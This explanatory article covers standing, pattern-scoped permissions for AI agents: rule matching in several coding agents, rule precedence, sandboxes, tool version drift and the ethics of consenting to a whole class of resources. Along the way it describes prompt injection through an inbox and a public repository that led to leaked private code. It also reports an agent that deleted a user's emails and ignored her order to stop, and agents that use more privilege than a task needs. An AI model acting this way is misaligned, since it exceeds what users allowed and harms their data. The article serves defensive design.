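# Standing permissions for AI agents that cover classes of resources

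## What a standing, pattern-scoped permission is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or placing an order, and other software carries them out. The model uses the result of each action to decide what to do next. Because these actions reach outside the conversation, agent products include a permission system that determines which ones are allowed. The simplest permission covers one action on one named thing, such as opening a particular file. A pattern-scoped permission covers an action on everything that fits a description, such as all files in a folder. If it is also standing, it remains in force after it is given and can last for months, so it also covers files created later.

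### Tool calls, prompts and the software that enforces the answer

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The application around the model reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a call to `get_weather` with the location New York as its only argument.

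The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common standard for discovering and calling such tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for the custom connector that each new data source used to need. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. The agent's application requests a list of the server's tools and later calls them by name, and the server may add or remove tools in between. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

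The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model may find and call them without being told to. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. Each application decides how to ask the person for approval.

Most applications use an approval prompt, a question a person answers before an action runs. The prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is typical. Before the agent runs a project's tests, it shows the command, `npm test`, and the user can choose Yes, No, a switch to automatic review, or "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The asterisk stands for any further text, so a user who picks the last option approves both this command and every later one that begins with `npm test`. According to Anthropic, the saved rule applies to all future sessions in the same code repository.

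Saved answers are stored as rules. An allow rule lets a matching action run without asking, an ask rule refers it to a person, and a deny rule blocks it. These rules work only because ordinary software enforces them outside the model. Claude Code checks each call against its rules regardless of what the model has concluded or what the user has told the model. An instruction alone is much weaker. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Yan's own system puts a proxy, an intermediary program, between the agent and the MCP server. The proxy receives every call before it takes effect and forwards it, blocks it or holds it for the user.

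### The parts of a grant

A grant is a recorded decision that lets an agent perform certain actions on certain resources. It stays on file after the approval, which is the moment of deciding. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) define a permission as a pair of one operation and one resource, and a grant confers one or more of these pairs.

Take a household that gets its bills by email. An assistant reads the mailbox, picks out the invoices and saves each attached PDF in a folder with the name Invoices. That job already needs two kinds of permission, to read messages and to write into the folder, and the owner of the mailbox could give either without the other. Written out in full, the grant answers six questions:

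- Who grants it? The owner of the mailbox. In a company, an administrator may also have set limits that no employee's approval can exceed.
- To which agent? This assistant, and not every program with a connection to the account.
- For which actions? Reading messages and saving attachments. Deleting and sending are not on the list.
- On which resources? Certain messages, and one folder.
- Under what conditions? Perhaps none. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a founding text of computer security, give the example of access only on weekdays between nine and four.
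- Until when? Until the job is done, until the owner closes the application, or with no end date.

Prompts seldom show all of this. The one for `npm test` shows the action and the pattern, but users have to check the documentation to learn that the saved rule applies to the whole repository. It is also harder to tell which agent a permission covers when an assistant delegates part of its work to another agent. Surapani and colleagues trace authority from the human user through the operator to the main agent and its sub-agents, and argue that each party should pass on no more authority than it has.

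### How long it lasts, and what it covers

Which resources a permission covers and when it ends are separate choices, though they are easy to confuse because a phrase like "always allow" seems to settle both.

A permission generally lasts for one action, for a session, or indefinitely. A standing grant stays in force for later actions without a new decision. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 research proposals and tried out five commercial agents. Some of the proposals copied the options familiar from phones, "Always", "Once" and "Never". The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked".

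The meaning of "session" depends on the product. The July 2026 revision of MCP removed the protocol's own concept of a session (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so each product has to define what "for this session" means in a permission prompt. In Claude Code, permission to edit files lasts until the session ends, while "don't ask again" for a shell command is permanent for that project, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. Michael and Roesner found that a new session in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, starts without the folder access that the user gave in earlier ones. However, an old session stays in the application's history and still has its access when someone reopens it, so the access may last longer than the user intended.

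The owner also chooses the grant's scope, either by naming each resource or by giving a description that resources must match. A pattern-scoped grant uses a description, which software checks each time the agent tries to use the grant. The grant's covered set is the set of resources that match the description at a given moment.

Crossing the two choices gives four grants that the household might make on a Monday morning, when three invoices are waiting:

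| | Resources by list | Resources by description |
|---|---|---|
| This session | File the attachments of these three messages before I close the application. | Until I close the application, file the attachment of any message with "invoice" in its subject line. |
| Indefinitely | You may return to these three messages whenever you like. | From now on, file the attachment of any message with "invoice" in its subject line. |

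If the three waiting messages are the only ones with that word in the subject line, all four grants cover the same messages at the moment of approval, and the owner would see no difference between them on the screen. On Tuesday the dentist sends a bill. Neither list covers it, and the standing list still covers the three messages that the assistant has already dealt with. The session-long description covers the bill only if the application is still open. The standing description covers this bill and the next one, so it is the only grant that provides the unsupervised filing the household wanted. Its coverage is also the hardest to foresee, because senders write the subject lines and a stranger can add a message to the covered set by typing one word.

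### A list fixes its members, a description does not

The difference can be put exactly. Let R(t) be the resources that exist at time t, and suppose the owner approves at time t₀. A list is a set L that the owner fixes at t₀, and from then on the grant covers the members of L that still exist. A description is a test d, and its covered set is

C(t) = { r in R(t) : r passes d at time t }.

The owner's decision fixes d, but C can change without a new decision. It can grow when a new resource passes the test, or when an old one comes to pass it, as when someone moves a private letter into a folder that the assistant may read. It can also shrink. If the electricity company starts writing "your bill" instead of "invoice", the assistant will quietly stop filing its messages.

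A person therefore cannot always tell from the wording on the screen which kind of permission they have granted. "File all the invoices in my inbox" is a list if the software identifies the invoices at once and stores them, but a description if it stores the sentence and tests messages against it as the agent reaches them.

The idea is much older than agents. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a user who may see every salary in a file that is under $15,000. A pay rise can remove an entry from that user's view without any change to the permission. They set protection by content aside as a research topic. Databases now offer something close to permission by description as a standard feature. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator can grant access to named tables or set default privileges for tables that do not exist yet. PostgreSQL's *ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES* manual page describes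 these defaults as permissions for "a whole class of objects rather than specific named objects". PostgreSQL applies them when someone creates a table, and a later change to the defaults affects only tables created after it. A pattern-scoped grant is instead tested at each use, so an edit to the description immediately affects existing resources as well as new ones.

Lists also have a weakness, because a listed resource can change without its name changing. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that a tool may begin to forward data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. An owner's approval of that tool by name would still apply, even though the tool has changed since she approved it.

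Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check of every access to every object, and they tell designers to be sceptical of schemes that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A pattern-scoped grant meets the requirement because the software checks every call. But it checks each call against the judgement a person made when granting the permission, and nothing in the mechanism updates that judgement.

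### Why agents sharpen an old trade-off

The usual standard for how much to grant is least privilege, also from Saltzer and Schroeder, under which a program should hold only the authority its task needs. Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. But an agent with narrow grants must stop and request more each time it needs something outside them, and people who face a stream of prompts tend to approve too much. Broad grants avoid these interruptions but leave the agent with authority it doesn't need.

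Spare authority is more dangerous in agents than in ordinary programs because of prompt injection, in which an agent reads text and wrongly follows it as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent has permission to read an inbox, and that attackers can use the same inbox to send it instructions. They treat the attack as borrowed authority. The sender of a false invoice has no rights in the household's folders, but the assistant does, and the text in the message leads the assistant to use those rights for the sender.

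Parkinson and colleagues consider a coding assistant that uses GitHub, a site where programmers store code. If a user connects the assistant with an older type of access token, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository the user can reach. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools. In a reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token that allowed the agent to read only that public repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to repair a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might involve another repository.

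This is where agents differ most from earlier software. A programmer knows which folders a backup script will touch, but a person who gives an agent a goal doesn't know what it will touch, because the agent picks its steps as it goes. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives its authority. Different plans for the same goal also need different permissions. The invoice assistant could read a PDF on the household's own computer or send it to an online service that extracts the amounts. Zhou and Zhang write the requirement as A(π) ⊆ G, meaning that the permissions A that a plan π needs must lie within the permissions G that the agent holds. An agent with a broad G has little reason to look for a plan that needs fewer permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary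 in over 30% of cases.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) disputes that a task's needs are unknowable in advance. It argues that companies gave employees broad, role-based permissions only because nobody could set up access afresh for every task. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can compute the permissions when it assigns the work, and the agent cannot misuse a credential it never received. This seems right for a task with a clear end, at least where the text settles which resources the agent will need. The method helps less with the invoices, because "File the bills as they come in" refers to messages that nobody has sent yet. Any permission computed from that sentence would itself have to describe a class of messages.

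A standing description may then be sensible for some jobs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues for default standing permissions where a task is routine, the stakes are low and the effects are easy to reverse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state between tasks, warns that such an agent can hold a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, and that usually no mechanism detects this. Filing invoices is only partly reversible. The owner can easily delete a wrongly saved PDF, but if the assistant has read a private message and passed its contents to someone outside, withdrawing the permission will not undo the disclosure.

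## How a pattern is matched to an agent's request

When an agent makes a tool call, the permission system compares part of the call's text with the patterns in its rules. The part it compares depends on the tool. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses the whole command for the terminal, the file path for an edit, the address for a web fetch and the query for a web search, according to its manual page *Tool Permissions*. For a move or a copy, it tests both the source and the destination. A rule about edits therefore applies based on the file's path, regardless of what the agent would write to the file.

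### The forms a pattern can take

In Claude Code, a rule is a tool name, optionally followed by a pattern in parentheses. `Read` covers every file the agent reads, while `Bash(npm run build)` covers a single command in Bash, a shell program that runs typed commands. A pattern without a wildcard must match the command exactly, so the same command with one extra option is not covered.

A wildcard, usually an asterisk, stands for any text. In Claude Code's command rules it also stands for spaces, so one asterisk can cover any number of arguments. Everything before the first asterisk must appear as written. `Bash(git log *)` lets the agent list a project's history in Git, a program that records versions of files, whereas `Bash(git *)` lets it run every Git command. Anthropic advises users to put the asterisk after the subcommand, the word that determines what the program does, such as `log`.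 Claude Code shows a warning at startup if an allow rule puts it earlier.

A pattern whose only wildcard is at the end is a prefix. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses prefixes for its command rules, but it compares whole words instead of characters. In an example from OpenAI's *Rules*, the pattern `["gh", "pr", "view"]` matches any command that starts with those three words, but doesn't match if an option comes between them. The writer of a rule can attach sample commands that the rule should and should not match, and Codex tests the rule against them when it loads the file.

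Zed uses regular expressions, a more precise notation, for all its patterns. For example, `^cargo\s+(build|test|check)` matches text that begins with `cargo`, a build tool for programmers, followed by at least one space and then `build`, `test` or `check`. Regular expressions are easy to get wrong. Without the `^`, this pattern can match in the middle of a command, and a rule about `rm`, the command that deletes files, also matches "storm" unless the user marks the word boundaries. Zed has a checker where users can test a rule on sample text.

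The same folder pattern can match different files in different products. In Claude Code, a single asterisk stays within one folder and a double asterisk reaches into subfolders, so `~/Documents/*.pdf` covers only the PDFs directly inside Documents. In OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, a single asterisk also matches the slash between folders, according to OpenCode's *Permissions*, so the same pattern covers the PDFs in every subfolder too. The match also depends on where the path starts. A Claude Code path that begins with `/` starts from a directory associated with the settings file that contains the rule. `Read(/secrets/**)` in a project's settings refers to that project's secrets folder, but in the user's personal settings it refers to a folder inside Claude Code's own configuration directory. A deny rule written that way in personal settings therefore doesn't protect the project's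 secrets folder.

Rules for websites specify a host, so `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` covers that host but not its subdomains. Rules for MCP tools use the server's names for its tools, so `mcp__github__get_*` covers every tool on the server named `github` whose name begins with `get_`. This is a reasonable way to allow reading, as long as the server's developers use `get_` only for tools that just read.

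### From a request to a decision

Claude Code takes a shell command through these steps when a person is answering its prompts:

1. It splits a compound command into parts wherever the shell would start another command, for example at `&&`, which means "then, if that worked".
2. It removes a few known wrappers, so that `timeout 30 npm test`, which stops the tests after 30 seconds, counts as `npm test`.
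3. If any part matches a deny rule, it refuses the whole command.
4. If any part matches an ask rule, it prompts.
5. If every part matches an allow rule or belongs to a built-in set of read-only commands, it runs the command without asking.
6. In all other cases it prompts.

Claude Code also prompts the user when it cannot fully parse a command or the command is longer than 10,000 characters. If a command sends its output to a file, Claude Code checks that file separately against the rules for editing, so permission to run a program does not include permission to write its output to whatever file the command names.

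Codex splits commands more cautiously. It splits only simple chains of commands made of plain words, and treats anything with variables, wildcards or loops as one long command. In that case, an allow rule for one of the commands inside doesn't approve any of it.

This procedure reads the same text differently when approving a command than when refusing one. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software around a model, explains that approval requires an exact reading of the command, while refusal has to catch whatever might be dangerous, and one reading cannot do both. In several cases, Claude Code also matches allow rules more narrowly than deny rules. An allow rule for `src/**` covers only the `src` folder at the top of the current directory, but a deny rule for `secrets/**` covers every folder of that name at any depth. A deny rule can cover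 all tools from all MCP servers with one wildcard, while an allow rule has to name the server. If the agent reaches a file through a symbolic link (an entry that points to a file elsewhere), an allow rule applies only when both the link and the file match, and a deny rule applies when either does.

Joshi's standard is that a command should run without a prompt only if the software interprets every character as the shell will. Joshi accepts that this means more prompts for odd but harmless commands. Joshi's own program, Crewroom, does not yet meet the standard.

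### Four rules and eight requests

Suppose a programmer writes these command rules, in this order:

1. Deny `aws *`
2. Allow `aws s3 ls`
3. Ask `git commit --amend *`
4. Allow `git commit *`

The `aws` program controls an account on Amazon's cloud service, and `aws s3 ls` only lists the storage areas in it. `git commit` records a set of changes to a project, and the `--amend` option replaces the latest record. The table shows Claude Code's answer to each of eight harmless requests, then the answer it would give if the last matching rule decided, as in OpenCode. The table assumes no other rules are in force.

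| Request | Rules that match | Deny, then ask, then allow | Last match decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git commit` | 4 | Runs | Runs |
| `git commit -m "Fix typo"` | 4 | Runs | Runs |
| `git commit --amend` | 3, 4 | Prompts | Runs |
| `git commit-graph write` | None | Prompts | Prompts |
| `aws --version` | 1 | Refuses | Refuses |
| `aws s3 ls` | 1, 2 | Refuses | Runs |
| `git commit -m "Fix typo" && npm test` | 4 for the first part, none for the second | Prompts | Prompts |
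| `git commit -m "Fix typo" && aws s3 ls` | 4 for the first part, 1 and 2 for the second | Refuses | Runs |

The fourth request is for `git commit-graph`, a separate command that builds an index to speed up searches of a project's history. It does not match rule 4, which requires a space or the end of the command after `git commit`. Without the space before the asterisk, the pattern `git commit*` would match, and the command would run without asking the programmer, who may never have heard of it. Rule 4 still matches `git commit` on its own, because both products let a final space and asterisk match nothing.

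Rule 2 has no effect in Claude Code because the broad deny rule comes first, even though the allow rule is more specific. The programmer can get the intended result only by removing rule 1. Then `aws s3 ls` runs, and every other `aws` command leads to a prompt. Claude Code does allow exceptions in a deny list for file paths, but not for commands. The user marks each exception with an exclamation mark and must place it after the rule it modifies.

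Under last-match order, the three answers that differ are all more permissive because an allow rule happens to come last each time. Swapping rules 1 and 2, and rules 3 and 4, would give Claude Code's answer to all eight requests. Last-match order can therefore reproduce Claude Code's results, and it can also express "no `aws` commands except this one", which Claude Code cannot. But a rule added later can undo an earlier refusal, and the order runs across several files. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, finds five layers in OpenCode, from the built-in defaults to the rules of the current session. To limit the risk of undoing a refusal, OpenCode never lets an "always" answer to a prompt override a deny rule in the configuration, and it applies a separate list of policies, which can only refuse, after everything else.

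The results in the table also hold only if there are no other rules. OpenCode's default configuration starts with a rule that allows everything, so in an ordinary installation `git commit-graph write` and `npm test` would run without a prompt.

Docker's agent checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules. With these rules, `git commit --amend` would run without a prompt, because the agent would check rule 4, which allows it, before rule 3, which asks. Docker's *Permissions* tells users who want the prompt to narrow or remove the allow rule. If no rule matches, the result depends on the session's safety mode. The "restricted" mode, for agents that run unattended, refuses everything that Docker has not classified as safe, and the "autonomous" mode runs everything. Zed uses the same order as Claude Code, but applies a few built-in rules against deleting whole system or home directories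 before any user's rules. If no rule matches, Zed uses its default settings for each tool and for all tools. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, the equivalent of a deny rule is to mark a terminal command `false`, but Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that this requires approval and does not block the command.

Deny-first order seems safer when several people write the rules, because someone who adds a refusal can be sure it will apply without reading everyone else's rules. Last-match order suits a single author who knows the whole list.

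### The name and the thing it reaches

All these rules check the text of a request, but the request's effect depends on what that text refers to when the request runs. For example, `npm test` runs whatever the project currently defines as its tests. That definition can change completely without any change to the command or the rule that allows it.

The resource that a name refers to can also change between the check and the action, a problem that security researchers call time of check to time of use. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of 66 tasks in which a combination of countermeasures cut the rate of such flaws from 12% to 8%. When one of Claude Code's own file tools opens an approved file, it rechecks that the path still leads to the approved location.

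A command can't be given this second check, because its text may not name the files it will touch. A command can also call the same program in a different form from the one in the rule. Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule for a command covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Microsoft calls VS Code's automatic terminal approval "a best-effort convenience", and Docker warns against relying on its rules to contain an untrusted agent.

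The vendors recommend a sandbox for that purpose. In Claude Code, the operating system uses it to restrict shell commands and every program they start. The restrictions apply regardless of the command's text, so commands inside the sandbox can run without a prompt. But University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a guide for staff and students, warns that the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. The agent can reach the same files through its built-in file tools, which the sandbox does not cover. Anthropic adds that MCP servers also run outside it. A deny rule for reading a folder covers the file tools and, once the sandbox is on, shell commands too, because Claude Code adds the paths in its permission rules to the sandbox's limits.

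### Deciding when a program opens the file

Text matching has failed in shipped products. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) lists filters that could not detect a command's effects among the causes of 52 of 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The reports cover 13 products and come mostly from bug trackers, social media and forums, where people write when something has gone wrong, so they show that the problem recurs but not how often it occurs in normal use. A badly fitting sandbox contributed to another 41 reports, some because it blocked legitimate work and some because it left files inside it unprotected.

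Their alternative, YoloFS, moves the decision to the moment when a program tries to use a file. It is a filesystem, the part of an operating system that stores and finds files, and it sits between the agent's commands and the disk. The agent can start a command without a prompt. When that command, or any program it starts, tries to use a file, YoloFS looks up the path and applies one of five policies:

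- Allow.
- Deny.
- Read-only.
- Ask before any access.
- Ask before a change, but allow reading.

If the policy is to ask, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. It refuses the operation if the user doesn't answer in time. Suppose a build command runs a downloaded component that tries to read the user's private login key. YoloFS shows the request to read the key, whereas an ordinary approval prompt would have shown the build command, which looks routine.

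Precedence works differently here too. A file follows its own policy if it has one, and otherwise that of the nearest folder above it that has one. The household from the invoice example could therefore deny access to the home folder but allow the Invoices folder inside it, and the assistant could still file the bills. In Claude Code, the broad deny rule would override the allow rule and block the filing. OpenCode would allow the filing only if the allow rule came after the deny rule in the list.

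YoloFS asks in advance about fewer things because it holds every change in a staging area until the user accepts it. The user can reject an unwanted edit at the end of the session. A prompt matters most before the agent reads a secret, because a read cannot be undone.

Zhong and colleagues counted interruptions as agents performed 112 routine tasks, each a single file operation inside the project, outside it or through a symbolic link. Claude Code completed 99% of the tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced the average number of interruptions per task from 0.9 to 0.4. GitHub Copilot's command-line agent averaged 1.3 interruptions and Google's Gemini CLI 2.2. Codex, which used a sandbox, also averaged 0.4 and completed every task, so deciding at the file level is not the only way to reduce prompts. A program answered every prompt, choosing "allow" and "don't ask again" whenever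 it could, so the test did not show whether people make better decisions about file paths than about commands.

In 11 further tasks, a command that looked routine also deleted or overwrote files. With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and undid it in 8 tasks, and in the other 3 the changes stayed in staging, where a user could have rejected them. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the remaining one. These results are good evidence for staging and undo but provide little evidence about the access rules, because the harm came from changing files, not reading them.

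YoloFS applies its policies to the files a command actually touches. It does not govern email or other online services. Because its policies go by path, a folder's policy also applies to anything someone later moves into the folder.

### Who may write the rules

Claude Code reads rules from the user's own settings, a file in the project and settings managed by an organisation. The project file lets a team agree on its rules once and share them with the code. But anyone who can change the project can change that file, and a downloaded project may contain rules written by a stranger. If Claude Code simply merged those rules with the user's own, the stranger could grant the agent permissions without the user's approval.

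Joshi sets out two ways to prevent this. The software can accept allow rules only from the user's own files, or it can accept them from a project once the user says they trust the folder. Claude Code does the second. It shows a dialog listing the allow rules and extra directories in the project's settings, and ignores them until the user accepts. The project's deny and ask rules apply at once, since they can only restrict the agent. Codex also loads a project's rules only if the user trusts its configuration. Claude Code applies the same check to the file where it saves the user's "don't ask again" answers if that file is part of the project's shared contents, because someone else might have written it.

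Accepting the trust dialog is a broad approval because a single answer activates every allow rule on the list, and Claude Code records the trust for the whole repository, not for each rule. Joshi notes that under the alternative, people who relied on a project's shared allow rules have to answer a prompt for each command until they write their own.

With Docker's agent, the question arises even without a shared project, because an agent's configuration can come from a web address and contain its author's rules. Docker combines the author's allow rules with the user's, so the author's rule can approve a call that the user never considered. A deny rule from either overrides the allow rules. The author can also set the default safety mode, even to the one that runs everything, but a mode the user has chosen takes precedence. Docker advises users to review other people's configurations before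 running them.

Organisations usually need rules that individual users and projects cannot loosen. In Claude Code, no other settings file or command-line option can override a managed permission rule, and an administrator can make the managed settings the only source of rules. OpenCode's policies can block a command for a whole organisation even if a project's own file allows it.

An agent that can edit files may also be able to write its own permissions, by editing the file that contains them. Joshi requires that saved grants go only into a file that the model cannot write to in any mode, and Crewroom passed tests of this with both its file tools and a sandboxed shell. YoloFS accepts rule changes and answers to prompts only from the user. Claude Code treats its own settings folder as a protected path, but one of its modes skips all permission prompts, including those for protected paths.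 Anthropic tells users to turn that mode on only in an isolated environment where the agent can do no damage.

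## How the reach of one approval grows

Even if nobody edits a saved rule, the agent can come to reach more under it than its owner had in view when she approved it. The covered set C(t) holds whatever exists and matches the grant's description at time t. The owner gave her approval at t₀, so she could have looked at the members of C(t₀), but not at anything that matched later. The later arrivals are the unreviewed part of the grant:

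U(t) = C(t) \ C(t₀),

where the backslash means "without". In the invoice household, the dentist's bill was the first member of U.

U is a minimum estimate of what the owner has not seen, because it excludes every file that was in the folder at approval. Few people open all of those files before they approve access, and some may have been rewritten since.

### Four ways for the reach to grow

An approval's reach grows most obviously when somebody creates a new resource that fits its description. Outsiders can often do this, for example by sending an email with "invoice" in the subject line, adding a file to a folder that collects downloads, or opening an issue on a software project's public list. A folder that only the owner can write to grows only by what she puts there. When she judges a description, it therefore matters who can create a matching item as well as how many items match today.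 An outsider who creates one gains no access to the household's files, but can put text in front of an agent that has access, and prompt injection needs little more than that. Tools can be new resources too, since a rule such as `mcp__github__get_*` also covers matching tools that the server's developers add later.

An old resource can also come to match a grant when someone moves, renames or relabels it, usually for an unrelated reason. A colleague tidying a shared drive may move a 2026 salary letter into that year's folder without knowing that an agent reads the folder. If a grant relies on labels, anyone who can edit the labels can widen it. A single move can also bring in many resources at once, such as ten years of letters.

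Sometimes the covered set stays the same but the tool's developer or operator changes the tool. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) describes a case in the GitHub MCP server. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 both accept a request to create a repository that gives only its name, but version 1.3 defaults to public and version 1.4 to private. An agent that has read the newer tool description can correctly leave the setting out when it wants a private repository. If the operator goes back to version 1.3 before the call runs, the repository will be public, even without an attacker. When the call explicitly asked for a private repository, both versions treated it as private.

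Changes to published tools are common. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, took a census of the public MCP registry in August 2026, when it listed 21,643 servers. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions. In 40.6%, the description or destination had changed at least once while the identifiers stayed the same. Many of these silent changes were probably just rewritten descriptions, since 36.4% of the servers had one. More seriously, 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. The registry also keeps no versions of the tool definitions, so the census could not detect changes in what the tools do.

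Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, tested behaviour directly by sending inputs to 59 tools on 16 published servers and recording the responses. They repeated the test eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools began responding differently, although the researchers had fixed the version of every server. The sample is small, and a different response is not necessarily harmful. Their proposed safeguard compares a tool's current responses with those recorded when the user first accepted it. This cannot detect a tool that returns the same answers while also copying the data elsewhere.

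Kim and Kang offer a stricter remedy. When the agent forms a call, their system records the current version of the tool and at most one successor whose effects a check has found acceptable for that call. After that, the set of permitted versions can shrink but never grow, whereas C(t) can do both. They tested the system on six waiting calls. A version change would have turned three of them from private to public. The system blocked those three and completed the others. Requiring the exact original version blocked all six, while approving the whole new release let all six through. Kim and Kang accept that an owner might instead approve any future version that meets a full statement of permitted effects. That would be a pattern-scoped grant over versions of a tool, and its safety would depend on how well the statement was written.

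Finally, the circumstances can change while the resource and the tool stay the same. Suppose the owner lets the assistant forward the household's bills to her husband, and in March they separate. The bills still match the permission, the address still works and the assistant does what it did in February, but she no longer wants it to. Often nobody controls such a change, and sometimes only the owner knows about it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a queued message that becomes invalid when a contact changes, and conclude that a system has to reassess authorisation as the work goes on. Researchers have studied the same problem with phone permissions.

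U(t) counts only new and moved resources. A weekly list of newly covered files would help the owner with those, but it would not show her changes to a tool or a marriage.

### Six months of one folder

Suppose the assistant may read everything in a folder with the name Scans, where the household keeps its scanned post. Four new files arrive each week and nobody deletes any. After 26 weeks the unreviewed part has 4 × 26 = 104 members. Suppose also that each new file has a 1% chance of being sensitive, meaning that the owner would not want the assistant to read it, and that the files are independent of one another. These numbers are only for illustration. The chance that all 104 files are harmless is 0.99^104, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one sensitive file is

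1 − 0.99^104 ≈ 65%.

The probability passes one half with the 69th file, in the eighteenth week. It depends heavily on the 1% rate. At 0.1%, the six-month probability is about 10%, and at 5% it is over 99%.

The weakest assumption is that each file is sensitive independently of the others, because sensitive files tend to cluster. An illness can lead to several hospital letters, for example, or a divorce to several letters from solicitors. The table keeps the average at 1.04 sensitive files per household and changes only how they are spread.

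| How sensitive files arrive | Chance of at least one in 26 weeks | Average number, if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, 1% of files | 65% | 1.6 |
| A whole week's post at a time, 1% of weeks | 23% | 4.5 |
| Only in one household in ten, where 10% of files are sensitive | 10% | 10.4 |
| All 104 files or none, 1% of households | 1% | 104 |

When sensitive files cluster in a few households, a bad outcome is less likely but larger. This helps if a single leaked letter does most of the damage. If the damage grows with each letter, the expected loss stays the same but falls on fewer people. In the third row, one household in ten is almost certain to have sensitive files in the folder and the rest have none, so the 10% average doesn't describe any of them. Clustering in time also makes spot checks less reliable. An owner who looks through the folder in April and finds only bills has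 learned little about June if someone in the household falls ill in May.

None of these figures, including the 1% chance, applies when an outsider deliberately sends a file to get a particular text into the folder.

### Is approving a class consent to its later members?

The permission system treats all 104 files as approved. It is a separate question whether the owner has consented to the reading of each one, in the sense that nobody wrongs her by doing it. The argument that she has goes like this:

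1. Consent is always to a kind of act, because nobody can know every fact about a particular act in advance.
2. Someone who consents to a kind of act permits every act of that kind, including acts she did not foresee.
3. The grant's description states the kind of act to which the owner consented.
4. To read a later file that fits the description is an act of that kind.
5. Therefore the owner has consented to the reading of that file.

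The first two premises have good support in philosophy. *The Scope of Consent*, an entry on the ethics of permission, argues that all consent is "broad" consent. Someone who lends a friend her camera doesn't know which pictures the friend will take, and someone who lends a car doesn't expect the driver to call for permission at every junction. A patient who lets a clinician take blood permits the use of a syringe made in Scotland, even if she doesn't know where it was made. The entry applies this to biobanks, which store human samples for research that nobody has planned yet. A donor can permit the whole class of research uses, but her consent does not extend to the police or insurance companies.

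O'Neill (2001) argues in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that consent is referentially opaque, which means that consent to something under one description does not carry over to other descriptions of the same thing. "The folder Scans" and "the folder with my husband's hospital letters" may pick out the same folder, but a person can consent to having the first read without consenting to having the second read. *The Scope of Consent* replies to this kind of worry by separating agreement from permission. A patient who never thought about where her syringe came from did not agree to a Scottish one, but she did permit it. This seems right about the syringe, but it leaves open which unknown facts are like the syringe's origin and which are like the hospital letters. The entry considers whether an unknown fact matters only if it would have changed the person's decision, but rejects this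 as the whole answer because people can regret a valid consent once they learn more.

In the folder example, the owner lets the assistant read everything in Scans in April, when it contains bills and guarantees. In June her husband starts treatment at a hospital and scans the letters into the same folder. The argument's fourth premise is true if the kind of act is "reading a file in Scans", but the third is a problem. She chose the folder as a convenient way to say "household paperwork", and from June it no longer held only that. The software stored the folder's path but not her reason for choosing it.

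How serious this is depends on what determines the scope of consent. In *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, Woodard asks whether people permit only what they intend to permit, or whether conventions play a larger part. The letters fall outside the April approval if intention decides, but "everything in Scans" may include them if the ordinary meaning of the words decides. A biobank can rely on a common understanding of what research is, but there is no comparable understanding of what "always allow" means for a folder whose contents change, so it is hard to rely much on convention here.

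The letters raise a further problem because they are about someone else. A person can normally waive only the duties that others owe to her. *The Scope of Consent* gives a case where it is clear what a person consented to, but her consent permits nothing because she no longer had the right to give it. Similarly, the owner's grant may well describe her husband's letters, but it cannot waive his claim to keep them private. He did put them in the folder, but that would count as consent only if he knew that the assistant reads the folder.

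The best reply is that people delegate by class all the time. A bookkeeper opens whatever is in the box of receipts, and a neighbour takes in whatever the postman brings. Asking about each item also has drawbacks. In the example, the owner would have to answer 104 prompts to catch about one sensitive file, and if she has stopped reading them by the hundredth, she may approve that file too. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, argue that consent cannot be fully specific and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. O'Neill's earlier point about opacity therefore does not justify a prompt for every file.

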